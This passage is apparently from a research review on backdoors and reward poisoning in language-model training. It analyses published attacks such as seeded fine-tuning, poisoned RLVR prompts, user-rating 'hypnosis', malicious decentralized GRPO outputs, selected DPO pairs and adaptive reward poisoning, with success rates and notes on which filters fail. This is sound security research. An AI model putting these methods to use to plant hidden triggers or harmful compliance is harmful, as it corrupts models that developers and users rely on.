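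An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive later clean training. After further training before release, the 7B model's backdoor still succeeded 74% of the time after SFT and 76% after GRPO, with no loss in the share of programming tasks the model solved. This attacker controls the model's parameters, which is far more access than contributing 90 fine-tuning examples.

An attacker can also plant a behavior during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then applied clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor made the agents run an attacker's script when a file path contained a certain company's name. The team drew 32 outputs per prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. The 4B model's success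 rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO.

Counting an attack as successful if one of 32 outputs contains the command is generous, but the measure is relevant to seeding because reinforcement learning also samples repeatedly. A success rate of 92.7% by this measure implies that the model produced the command in at least about 8% of individual outputs on average. For a trigger that does not occur in normal text, the final rate was 10.5%, which implies an average of at least 0.35%. Models without the poison never produced the command. Even the lower rate would give a corrupted reward some outputs to reinforce, but Hu and colleagues used only clean rewards.

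Hu and colleagues' results also bear on Qwen3 1.7B's resistance. After GRPO, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 13.1% for a 0.6B model, 51.9% for a 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. This fits the idea of a capacity threshold, but Hu and colleagues' 1.7B model kept much of its backdoor, and Zhan and colleagues found no steady increase with size. Since small models don't generally lose planted behaviors, something about poisoned PPO must have contributed to Qwen3 1.7B's resistance.

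*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) may explain why the outcomes differ. It uses ideas from population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning will change a behavior's frequency, based on how common the behavior is after SFT and how much advantage the reward gives it. Training amplifies a behavior with a positive advantage, suppresses one with a negative advantage and leaves one with no advantage near its starting frequency. The report applied this to unwanted habits such as needless formatting, not to backdoors. But clean safety training plausibly gives compliance a negative advantage that spreads to triggered prompts, while Zhan and colleagues' programming reward gives the leak an advantage of about zero. A poisoned reward can make the advantage positive, and seeding determines how common the behavior is when reinforcement learning begins.

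### Whether a poisoned reward works alone

Rando and Tramèr claim in a footnote that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but Sanderson and colleagues found that reward poisoning without seeding achieves almost nothing at 5%. The runs behind the earlier 5% threshold combined seeding with reward poisoning, and in both papers this combination can work at that rate. The conflict is therefore only about reward poisoning alone, for which Rando and Tramèr give one sentence and no success rate, while Sanderson and colleagues' result comes from different models.

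| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Llama-3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
| Fine-tuning data | preferred answers from the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets | general instructions and 4,500 dedicated refusal examples |
| Trigger | a conspicuous word | an ordinary sentence |
| Test prompts | from the harmlessness dataset, like the PPO prompts | from the refusal dataset, unlike the PPO prompts |
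| Main measure | a clean reward model's scores | share of answers that comply, plus a clean reward model's scores |

Differences in refusal training could be enough to explain why the two papers disagree. A preferred answer in the harmlessness data is only the less harmful of two, and some of these answers are evasive or partly compliant. A model that imitates them may comply with several percent of harmful requests, while a model trained on thousands of firm refusals may comply with almost none. The first model would trigger a poisoned reward often enough to learn it without any seeding. Both papers could then be right, and the effect of reward poisoning would depend on how thoroughly the developer had taught the model to refuse.

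The test prompts could also matter. Sanderson and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to one kind of prompt but measured compliance on another, which they had trained the model to refuse. They would have missed a backdoor that worked only on prompts like those in PPO. The trigger might also have been harder to learn, since an ordinary sentence stands out less than a word in capitals. The choice of measure is less likely to be the cause, because the reward-model scores for Llama-3 8B also showed no effect without seeding.

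### An experiment that would decide it

The direct test holds the corrupted reward fixed and varies only how likely the model is to produce the behavior before reinforcement learning. Clay and colleagues used this design without an attacker. For each task, they fine-tuned one copy of the model to make the target behavior more likely and another to make its probability nearly zero, then compared both with the unmodified model under reinforcement learning. A version for poisoned rewards would use the same reward model and PPO prompts in every run, with the trigger in 5% of the prompts, and starting policies that comply with triggered prompts at several measured rates.

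The table shows the results expected from sampling alone, with about 2,100 triggered rollouts per pass. It uses the idealized curve and the earlier illustrative assumption that 50 hits double the probability of a rare behavior.

| Starting compliance on triggered prompts | Hits in one pass if the policy did not change | Passes needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 210 | 0.5 |
| 1% | about 21 | 4 |
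| 0.1% | about 2 | 34 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 340 |

The exact numbers depend on the assumption, but the tenfold steps do not. If a policy that starts at 1% fails after one pass and succeeds after several, too few hits caused the failure. If its compliance levels off well below half, the KL penalty or a weak reward is more likely to be the cause. Repeating the runs with a much smaller penalty would distinguish between these two causes.

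Seeding also teaches the model to connect the trigger with compliance, which might help the attacker beyond supplying hits. Researchers could test this by bringing a second set of policies to the same compliance rates as the seeded ones, but by making them slightly less likely to refuse any harmful request, with or without the trigger. If only the starting probability matters, both sets should learn the backdoor about equally fast. If the seeded policies learn much faster, seeding helps an attacker more than the higher hit rate alone would.

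Each condition would need several runs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that the expected number of GRPO groups containing a success determined whether training discovered a new action, and that near the threshold the outcome depended on chance. The paper did not test PPO, but a policy expected to produce two hits has about a one-in-seven chance of producing none, so one failed run at 0.1% would be weak evidence that the next would fail.

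## Supplying the behavior while training runs

An attacker can get the target behavior into the rollouts without seeding the starting policy. The attacker can write prompts that make the behavior likely. If other machines contribute outputs to the training run, the attacker can also write some of those outputs. Methods that learn from stored preference pairs, such as DPO, don't need the policy to produce the behavior.

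### Prompts that raise the odds

*Backdoors in RLVR* describes an attack in which the attacker only adds prompts to a training set for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each poisoned prompt ties a harmful request to a problem with a checkable answer, so that refusing usually leaves the problem unsolved and earns no reward, while complying can earn the full reward. Training therefore reinforces harmful answers even though the program that checks answers works correctly.

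The checker doesn't enforce this link. A model that solved the problem and declined the harmful request would also earn the full reward, so the attack only works if the policy follows the pattern the prompt sets. The prompt also has to make the policy comply some of the time. It does this with a long instruction, which also serves as the trigger after training.

The paper's experiments added 200 such prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary problems, a poisoning rate of about 2%, and trained five models with GRPO. On the mathematics task, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 12.1% to 74.4%, compared with 13.5% after training on the ordinary problems alone. The poisoned model did about as well on mathematics as the cleanly trained one, and its safety score on prompts without the trigger was almost the same (32.1 compared with 32.5).

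These success rates make the change look larger than it was. The paper counts an attack as successful if any of eight outputs is harmful, so a rate of 74.4% could mean that as few as about 9% of individual outputs were harmful. The starting rate also appears to come from requests without the trigger. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported 13.9% matches the average of its three benchmark scores without the trigger. With the trigger, the untrained model already averages 23.5%. Training still had a large effect, raising the 7B model's average score for harmful behavior from 0.05 to 0.35.

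The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Before the attack, the paper tested candidate prompts on stand-in models from the Llama 3 family. It kept only prompts on which those models sometimes solved the problem and answered the harmful request, then chose the ones whose outcomes varied most between attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B without each of these steps.

| | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | StrongReject |
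|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no trigger | 2.0% | 23.0% | 16.9% |
| Untrained, with trigger | 18.0% | 31.0% | 21.4% |
| Full attack | 59.0% | 64.5% | 72.0% |
| Without keeping only prompts that sometimes worked | 9.3% | 32.8% | 25.8% |
| Without choosing prompts with varied outcomes | 42.6% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

On HarmBench, leaving out the first step cut the success rate from 64.5% to 32.8%. The trigger already achieves 31.0% on the untrained model, so training without it added almost nothing. On JailbreakBench, the trained model's success rate with the trigger was lower than the untrained model's. The same algorithm, reward and number of poisoned prompts therefore produced either a strong backdoor or practically none, depending on whether the prompts already worked on similar models.

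Both steps select for the conditions GRPO needs. A prompt's outcomes vary most when it succeeds half the time. By the earlier formula for mixed groups, a group of eight outputs from such a prompt contains both successes and failures 99% of the time, compared with 8% for a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time. Choosing prompts whose outcomes vary on the stand-in models therefore makes it likely that almost every group will give the policy something to learn from.

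This is good evidence that on-policy training needs to sample a behavior before it can reinforce it, but the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of how common the harmful answers were. The first step also removed prompts whose math problem the stand-in models couldn't solve. A policy that complied with the harmful request but got the math wrong would get no reward, so some of the unfiltered prompts may have failed because the problems were too hard. A cleaner test would hold difficulty fixed and vary only how often the model complies.

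Repeated sampling helps explain why 200 poisoned prompts were enough. With eight outputs per prompt and five passes through the data, the policy produced about 8,000 outputs to these prompts. Even if only 5% had been harmful, that would have been 400 harmful outputs. Rando and Tramèr's first successful run had more than ten times as many triggered prompts, but if the policy produced one output for each, it produced only about 2,100.

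The paper also found that the attack worked about equally well with more ordinary problems, as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite for PPO, where the poisoning rate mattered more than the count. The results may differ because GRPO compares each output only with others for the same prompt, so ordinary problems don't affect the coefficients in a poisoned group. Another possible reason is that the long trigger makes poisoned prompts easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, which would limit how much safe behavior on ordinary prompts carries over to poisoned ones.

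### Why RLHF looked hardest to attack

*Backdoors in RLVR* compared its attack with poisoned supervised fine-tuning and with Rando and Tramèr's attack on RLHF. Fine-tuning was the most efficient, needing about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 poisoned prompts under GRPO. RLHF was the hardest to attack and produced the weakest backdoor. According to the paper, this is because the attacker has to poison both the reward model and the data, and the resulting signal is still too weak to change the policy much.

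The comparison can't rank the training algorithms because the attacks also used different triggers and prompts. In the GRPO attack, the trigger was a long instruction that itself made compliance more likely, and the prompts had passed the selection described above. In the RLHF attack, the trigger was a single made-up word that doesn't itself encourage compliance, and it was added to randomly chosen conversations. If PPO used only the 50 to 200 poisoned prompts reported for each method, it also had at most a tenth as many as Rando and Tramèr's first successful run. RLHF might have done much better with prompts that made a harmful answer more likely.

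The fine-tuning and RLHF attacks used the same made-up word, which makes them easier to compare. Fine-tuning on 50 examples that included the harmful answers taught the model the backdoor. In RLHF, the policy had to produce those answers through its own sampling, and it hardly learned the backdoor. Rarely sampling the harmful answers would explain this, but so would a reward model that had not learned the poisoned preference well.

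Fine-tuning was efficient but had a drawback for the attacker. The table compares the two successful methods on Qwen2.5-3B, with 200 poisoned items each. The unfamiliar tasks cover harmful use of tools and harmful code. The last row shows the success rate after a defense called CROW, which retrains the model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input.

| | Original model | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
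|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on familiar kinds of request | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Attack success on unfamiliar tasks | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| Attack success after CROW | 13.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

Rando and Tramèr had also found that a backdoor learned through PPO generalized further than one learned through fine-tuning alone. The contrast here is probably exaggerated, because the GRPO trigger urges the model to comply on any task and the made-up word does not. The paper concedes that the long trigger is also easier to detect than a single word.

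### Users who induce an output and then rate it

The same idea works for an attacker who can only chat with a model and rate its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who prompts a model to produce a false claim or insecure code, then rates that output positively. If the developer later trains on user feedback, the rating rewards that output.

They give three conditions for a useful prompt. It should resemble the questions on which the attacker later wants the behavior to appear, make the model produce the target output with more than negligible probability, and not make that output certain. The last two conditions mean that the probability should again be well away from 0 and 1.

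When prompts left the choice between a true and a false answer to chance, GPT-5 gave the false one in 43% of attempts, Qwen2.5-7B in about 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%. On ordinary prompts, a model would almost never make such a false claim, for example by describing an invented animal.

But the attacker wants the model to repeat the claim when nobody asks for it. Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about the invented animal, without the prompt used to induce the claim. The model chose the false description 51% of the time, up from 5%, and 65% of the time if the poisoned prompts had also included the target question.

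The effect was much weaker on open-ended questions. After training on up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model answered questions about invented animals and false financial news as it had before training. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. A model may start picking false descriptions from a list long before it is likely to write them itself.

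Insecure code was the exception, since with only 200 poisoned examples the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model toward something it already knows how to do is easier than making it assert a new fact. This supports the view that attackers do best by rewarding existing behavior, even when they can induce a rare one.

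None of these experiments used on-policy reinforcement learning. The main ones used KTO, which learns from stored outputs marked good or bad. Hillel and colleagues also assembled the training answers from files prepared in advance instead of sampling them from the model in response to the inducing prompts. They showed that prompts can elicit the false claim and that training on such claims can change a model, but they tested the two steps separately.

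They also report far smaller figures for DPO, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, though they describe the results as comparable. So the choice of training method matters a good deal, even among methods that learn from stored text.

If a developer used the same feedback to train a reward model and then ran PPO, the policy would almost never write the false description in answer to ordinary questions, so PPO would have almost nothing to reinforce. The attack would work only if the prompts that induce it also appeared among the PPO prompts and the behavior then spread from those prompts to ordinary questions.

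The attack on verifiable rewards avoids this last difficulty because the attacker plans to use the inducing prompt again after training, so the behavior doesn't have to spread to ordinary prompts. The nearly unchanged safety score suggests that it mostly didn't. Hillel and colleagues' attack does depend on that spread, which barely happened for new facts in open-ended answers. Prompts that make the behavior more likely are therefore better suited to planting a backdoor than to changing how a model answers everyone.

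### Outputs from other participants

Generating rollouts takes much of the computing time in reinforcement learning, and several machines can share the work. In decentralized GRPO, independent participants generate outputs and exchange them as text. Each participant then scores all the outputs and updates its own copy of the model. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) asked what happens if some participants submit outputs they wrote themselves.

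In the experiments, a quarter of the outputs came from a malicious participant. The honest participants trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics or programming problems, with a reward that checked little more than the format and the final answer. The malicious participant submitted correct solutions with something added, such as an irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning. The reward gave no credit for the phrase, but GRPO applies one coefficient to every token of an output, so when a correct solution scored above its group's average, training reinforced the phrase along with the solution.

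During the first 15 updates, the honest models often wrote versions of the phrase that were a word or two off. Within about 40 updates, they were writing the phrase in nearly all of their own answers. Blagoev and colleagues chose it because a model would be unlikely to write it, and they argue that almost any text would work. With 32 problems per update and 12 outputs per problem, the attacker had supplied about 3,800 copies of the phrase by the fortieth update, while ordinary sampling might not have produced any.

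The two-outcome policy from earlier shows why the phrase's rarity hardly mattered. Suppose that outsiders supply a share q of each group, that all their outputs contain the behavior and earn the full reward, and that all other outputs do neither. GRPO then gives each supplied output a coefficient of √((1 − q)/q) and each of the others −√(q/(1 − q)). Adding up their effects on θ, the logit of the target behavior, gives

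dθ/dt = √(q(1 − q)).

The probability p has dropped out, because the attacker sets the number of hits. The time for p to reach one half is

ln((1 − p)/p) / √(q(1 − q)).

With a quarter of the outputs poisoned, this is about 32 for a behavior that starts at a probability of one in a million and about 80 for one that starts at 10⁻¹⁵. In the same units, on-policy GRPO with groups of eight takes about 380,000 and 380 trillion, respectively. When the outputs are supplied, the wait grows with the logarithm of 1/p, as in supervised fine-tuning, rather than in proportion to 1/p, where p is the behavior's starting probability.

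The formula also predicts that the rate, √(q(1 − q)), is highest when the share of poisoned outputs, q, is one half. At one fifth, the rate is still 80% of that maximum. Blagoev and colleagues reached the same conclusion by plotting how strongly poisoned outputs affect the update. In practice, honest outputs also earn rewards, and they do so more often as the models improve, which shrinks the attacker's advantage. The attacks mostly took longer to succeed on a 3-billion-parameter model that solved more of the problems on its own.

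A KL penalty gave little protection. Blagoev and colleagues tried weights of 0.01 and 0.1, and both did more to slow legitimate learning than to stop the phrase. They then tested two filters. One checked whether each token in a submitted output was among the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The other used a larger model to judge whether the output was correct and free of irrelevant material.

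| Added behavior | Result without a filter | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | nearly 100% of answers | stopped it | stopped it |
| Use of the attacker's code library | just over 50% | stopped it | stopped it |
| A false sum | about 90% | did not stop it | models unlearned it after about 50 updates |
| Needlessly long solutions | length more than doubled | did not stop it | did not stop it |

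The token check in effect tests whether sampling protects a model. It discards outputs that the policy could not have produced under the sampling settings in use, which partly restores the conditions of on-policy training. With the check in place, the model did not learn the improbable phrase or the unfamiliar library. The false sum and the long solutions passed the check because the model could plausibly have written them itself. It had in fact written the long solutions, since the attacker sampled the model many times and submitted the longest correct answer.

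However, the check is weaker than on-policy sampling because it tests each token separately. If each token in a five-token string has a probability of 1% and ranks among the top 50, the string passes, although the policy would write it only once in ten billion attempts. The check also doesn't measure how often a permitted output would occur, so a participant can submit a one-in-a-thousand answer every time and each copy will pass. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter method in which participants share their random seeds so that others can reproduce each output exactly. This requires every participant to run the same model with perfectly reproducible arithmetic.

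Few developers train models this way, and Blagoev and colleagues knew of no decentralized system in active use that pays its participants. But even in centralized training, a developer who mixes outputs from another model or a public dataset into the rollouts, without correcting for where they came from, gives whoever wrote those outputs the same opportunity.

### What GRPO's robustness covers

Sanderson and colleagues claim that rule-based GRPO, which has no preference labels to corrupt, is robust to preference poisoning. This is consistent with the successful attack in *Backdoors in RLVR*, because that attack corrupts the prompts.

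Sanderson and colleagues also mention decentralized GRPO but set it aside because they assume that one trusted operator runs the training. Their claim therefore doesn't cover poisoned outputs either. A developer who switches from RLHF to verifiable rewards removes one route of attack but still has to know where the prompts and rollouts come from.

### Preference pairs that supply the text

Under DPO, an attacker who can write the preferred answers chooses the text that the model learns from. Most DPO experiments only let the attacker add triggers and swap labels, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack, but even then the dataset already contains the harmful answer.

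*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the 2024 preprint discussed earlier, and it repeats the contrast between 0.5% poisoning for DPO and at least 4% for PPO. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO themselves. Sanderson and colleagues cite this work as having established that DPO is more vulnerable, but it compares selected pairs under DPO with random ones under PPO.

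To select the pairs, an attacker also has to know the target model, because the most influential pairs differ between models. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B hardly overlapped with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, and that Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would probably lose much of the benefit of selecting pairs.

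They suspect that PPO resists this kind of selection because it learns in two stages, first a reward model and then a policy. If so, the resistance comes from the first stage, since Rando and Tramèr's selected pairs had already failed to help when the reward model was trained. The trigger also mattered a great deal for DPO. Without one, even selected pairs had to make up about 25% of the data, and at that level they did as much damage as randomly chosen pairs did at 50%.

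A better comparison comes from Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with one trigger in the fine-tuning data and another in the preference data, which tested both PPO and DPO. The policy had not seen the second trigger before the later stage began. Under PPO, that trigger had almost no effect with 3% of the pairs poisoned. Under DPO, with only 1% poisoned, the average score given by a clean reward model fell from 1.14 to −5.23, which indicates much more harmful answers.

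Sampling would explain this gap, but so would a weakly corrupted reward model or the team's use of LoRA for PPO alone.

PPO kept up with DPO in Dutta and colleagues' experiment, where the models had already trained on poisoned fine-tuning data with the same trigger, but fell far behind in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, where the policy had not seen the behavior with the trigger beforehand. This pattern is expected if DPO's main advantage is that it supplies the text. However, the two studies used different models, and only comparing runs with and without seeding in the same setup could confirm this explanation.

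## Whether training reaches behaviors the starting model almost never shows

An attacker who can't seed the behavior, write the training prompts or supply outputs must rely on the policy to produce the behavior by itself. Researchers have studied a closely related question, whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve mathematics and programming problems that it almost never solved before or only makes its existing abilities more reliable.

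### Problems the starting model could already solve

Both sides of this dispute rely on a measure called pass@k. For one problem, researchers sample k outputs and record a 1 if at least one is correct and a 0 otherwise. The average over a benchmark is the share of problems that the model can solve within k attempts. To reduce noise, they usually sample n outputs, where n is at least k, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

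1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The result is the probability that a random choice of k outputs includes a correct one. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also gives credit for solutions that turn up once in a few hundred attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during one GRPO run on competition mathematics.

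| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. In another comparison, a trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, and its starting model had solved all 19 and four others. The starting models' results don't seem to come from lucky guesses. When Yue and colleagues read one starting model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one valid solution for 24.

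Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what a trained model can do. If this also holds for poisoned rewards, training can't reinforce a behavior that the starting model never shows.

That would protect a model less than it seems to. A model that shows a behavior once in 1,000 outputs has a 64% chance of showing it within 1,024 attempts, so by this measure the behavior would usually count as an existing ability. Results from mathematics may also make an attacker's task look harder than it is. Each problem has its own answer, so a success on one problem helps with the next only if the method carries over. A poisoned reward can favor the same behavior on every prompt, so each rewarded output makes that behavior more likely on all of them.

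### Problems gained and problems lost

The leading evidence that training can reach behaviors the starting model almost never shows comes from ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers reported progress on tasks where the starting model did poorly, such as puzzles with letter-shaped figures.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models themselves. It compared the models before and after training problem by problem, because an average score can hide newly solved problems if the model stops solving others. The first three models in the table were allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the benchmark, and OLMo-2-1B was allowed 256. The last column gives the newly solved problems as a share of those the starting model had never solved.

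| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Share of unsolved problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 4.3% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that losses outnumber gains for every model they tested. Losing the ability to solve some mathematics problems matters to a developer who wants a more capable model, but not to an attacker. The relevant result for the attack is that training made about one in twenty of the previously unsolved problems solvable.

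Some of these gains are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 5,000 outputs both before and after training, a test with 4,096 attempts each time has about a one-in-four chance of recording a gain, and the same chance of recording a loss. The strongest cases are three puzzle tasks on which ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' standard the model learned nothing new. The same increase in a planted behavior would still concern a developer.

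Newer work hasn't settled the dispute. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on grade-school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, although those who think training adds new abilities would also predict a rise in pass@256.

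*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass through the training data. The model began to solve a "non-trivial fraction" of them, but over time it increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Selecting problems this way can produce apparent gains even if the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 500 outputs has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 256. Another result in the paper is harder to explain this way. When training updated the model only on the hardest group of problems, labeled as zero successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's.

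*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses that resembles the crowding out described earlier. In its simplified setup, a prompt has a common wrong answer and a rare correct one, and training can converge on the wrong answer before the model has sampled the correct one.

### From no successes to nearly all

Sun and colleagues found a much larger change than any of these. They wrote a set of artificial programming problems called DELTA, some of which ask for a program that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The programs use a language they invented, so no model could have seen solutions in training. On one family of these problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

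They trained the model on 742 similar problems in three ways:

- With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, the model made no progress.
- With a reward for the share of test cases passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then leveled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
- With the second reward as a warm-up and the first reward afterward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then shot up. The final model solved essentially all of the test problems.

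Sun and colleagues call the sudden jump grokking, a term for abrupt learning after a long plateau. The jump may not need a special explanation, because the idealized curve for a rare behavior has the same shape. At 768 rollouts per step, 450 steps contain about 346,000 rollouts. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 35 successes, and each one would make the next more likely. On this reading, partial credit only raised the success rate from practically zero to a level at which the model could learn the complete solution from rare successes.

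This is better evidence than Clay and colleagues' partial-credit experiments, in which the two successes started at 0.48% and 3.92%, not at practically zero.

Partial credit can also leave a policy stuck at a near-miss. A program that passes nine tests out of ten already gets 90% of the reward, so the last step adds little. Clay and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model they had fine-tuned to write the movie quote fairly often. After training with partial credit, it wrote the exact quote less often than after training with the all-or-nothing reward. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the reward partway through training, which an attacker with a single poisoned reward model can't do. But the attacker could achieve much the same effect with a reward model that gives a little credit for near-misses and a lot more for the complete behavior.

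The method failed on a harder family of robot problems, where the share of tests passed rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a complete solution. Both here and where the method worked, the partial credit came from real tests of correctness, so passing more of them usually meant the program was closer to correct. A poisoned reward model may not give similar partial credit for getting closer to the behavior it rewards.

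### What a secret string would need

The wait for a rare string depends heavily on whether fragments of it earn reward. In the earlier five-token example, each token has a probability of one in 1,000. If only the complete string earns the bonus b, the idealized wait until the policy writes it half the time is about 10¹⁵/b.

Suppose the reward model gives a fifth of the bonus for each correct token, in order. The policy learns the first token in about 5,000/b, then the second, and so on, for a total of about 25,000/b. An all-or-nothing behavior that starts at one in 25,000 takes equally long. With 50 hits per doubling, the limit for the earlier run of 800,000 rollouts was a starting rate of about one in 11,000, so learning the string would take two or three such runs. With GRPO it could take only one, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of splitting the bonus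 when the other outputs score the same.

The order of the tokens matters too. If the reward model reacts only to the last two, the policy gets no reward for producing the first three, so it would have to reach the last two some other way.

The fragments that a poisoned reward model rewards probably depend on the trigger string. If the string consists of ordinary words, those words appear in both preferred and rejected responses in the clean preference pairs, which should teach the reward model not to reward them on their own. If it consists of strange tokens, the clean pairs don't correct the reward model, and a fragment may receive much of the bonus, but the policy is also much less likely to write a strange token. An attacker who can edit responses could train the reward model to reward fragments by including pairs in which the preferred response contains only a fragment of the string.

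A graded feature such as length doesn't pose this problem, because every small increase can raise the score. Whether training on a poisoned reward will produce a rare behavior therefore depends on how much reward the policy gets for coming close, as well as how often it produces the behavior in full.

### A reward that follows the learner

An attacker who can keep changing the reward during training can create such a path deliberately. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared this kind of attack with a fixed corruption of the reward. The learner was far simpler than a language model. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward of every action in every state. The learner usually took the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picked an action at random.

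The attacker sees the table and can raise or lower each reward by up to a limit Δ. The attacker wants the learner to prefer a chosen action in each of a few target states. If the corruption is fixed, the attacker has to wait until the learner happens to visit all the relevant states, and the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The adaptive attack starts with the target state that is hardest to reach. It rewards moves toward that state, then rewards the chosen action there, and goes on to the next target without undoing the last one. Zhang and colleagues proved that on grid-like maps the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states, if the attacker may change rewards by enough and the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

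In a chain of five states, the fixed attack took about 9,430 steps and the adaptive one about 30. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, because its limit on each change was five times as large. When the limit was 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones. But when Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds the same large limit on chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with chain length for the best fixed attack they found, and only linearly for the adaptive attacks.

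In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. An adaptive attacker could reward the first token of a secret string until the policy wrote it routinely, then move on to the second. This would reduce the exploration needed by an amount similar to partial credit, without relying on the reward model to give any.

However, the usual RLHF sequence doesn't allow this, because the developer finishes training the reward model before PPO begins. An attacker would need a system that keeps learning from new ratings, such as a chatbot that its developer repeatedly retrains on user feedback. The attacker would also need to know how far the policy had progressed. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see everything, including the policy's progress.

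Their learner also had a minimum rate of exploration, which language models lack. With ε set to 0.1 and two actions to choose from, it tried each action at least 5% of the time, however bad the action looked. If a language model chose at random from 100,000 tokens a tenth of the time, each token would be guaranteed only about one appearance per million choices, and the text would be unreadable.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack fails, however long it runs, if the attacker can change rewards by too little. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two states and two actions in which no permitted change is enough. In that example, the attacker can't change the rewards for the target actions and must keep all other rewards between 0 and 1. A corrupted reward model doesn't face the first restriction, since its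 purpose is to give the target behavior too much reward. These results concern whether the corrupted reward can make the behavior worth choosing, not whether the learner ever tries it.

### How a common behavior can carry a rare one

Training can also make a rare behavior more likely without paying for any part of it, by reinforcing a common behavior that resembles it.

Suppose that whenever training raises the logit of a common behavior by one, it also raises the logit of a related rare behavior by κ. Taking the common behavior from 5% to 95% raises its logit by 5.9. The odds of the rare behavior then increase 19-fold if κ is 0.5 and 361-fold if κ is 1. With κ at 1, a one-in-a-million behavior ends up at about one in 2,800, which is common enough for a corrupted reward to reinforce in a long run. A string that starts at 10⁻¹⁵ would still be far too rare, and a random string probably has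 no related common behavior that could raise its odds.

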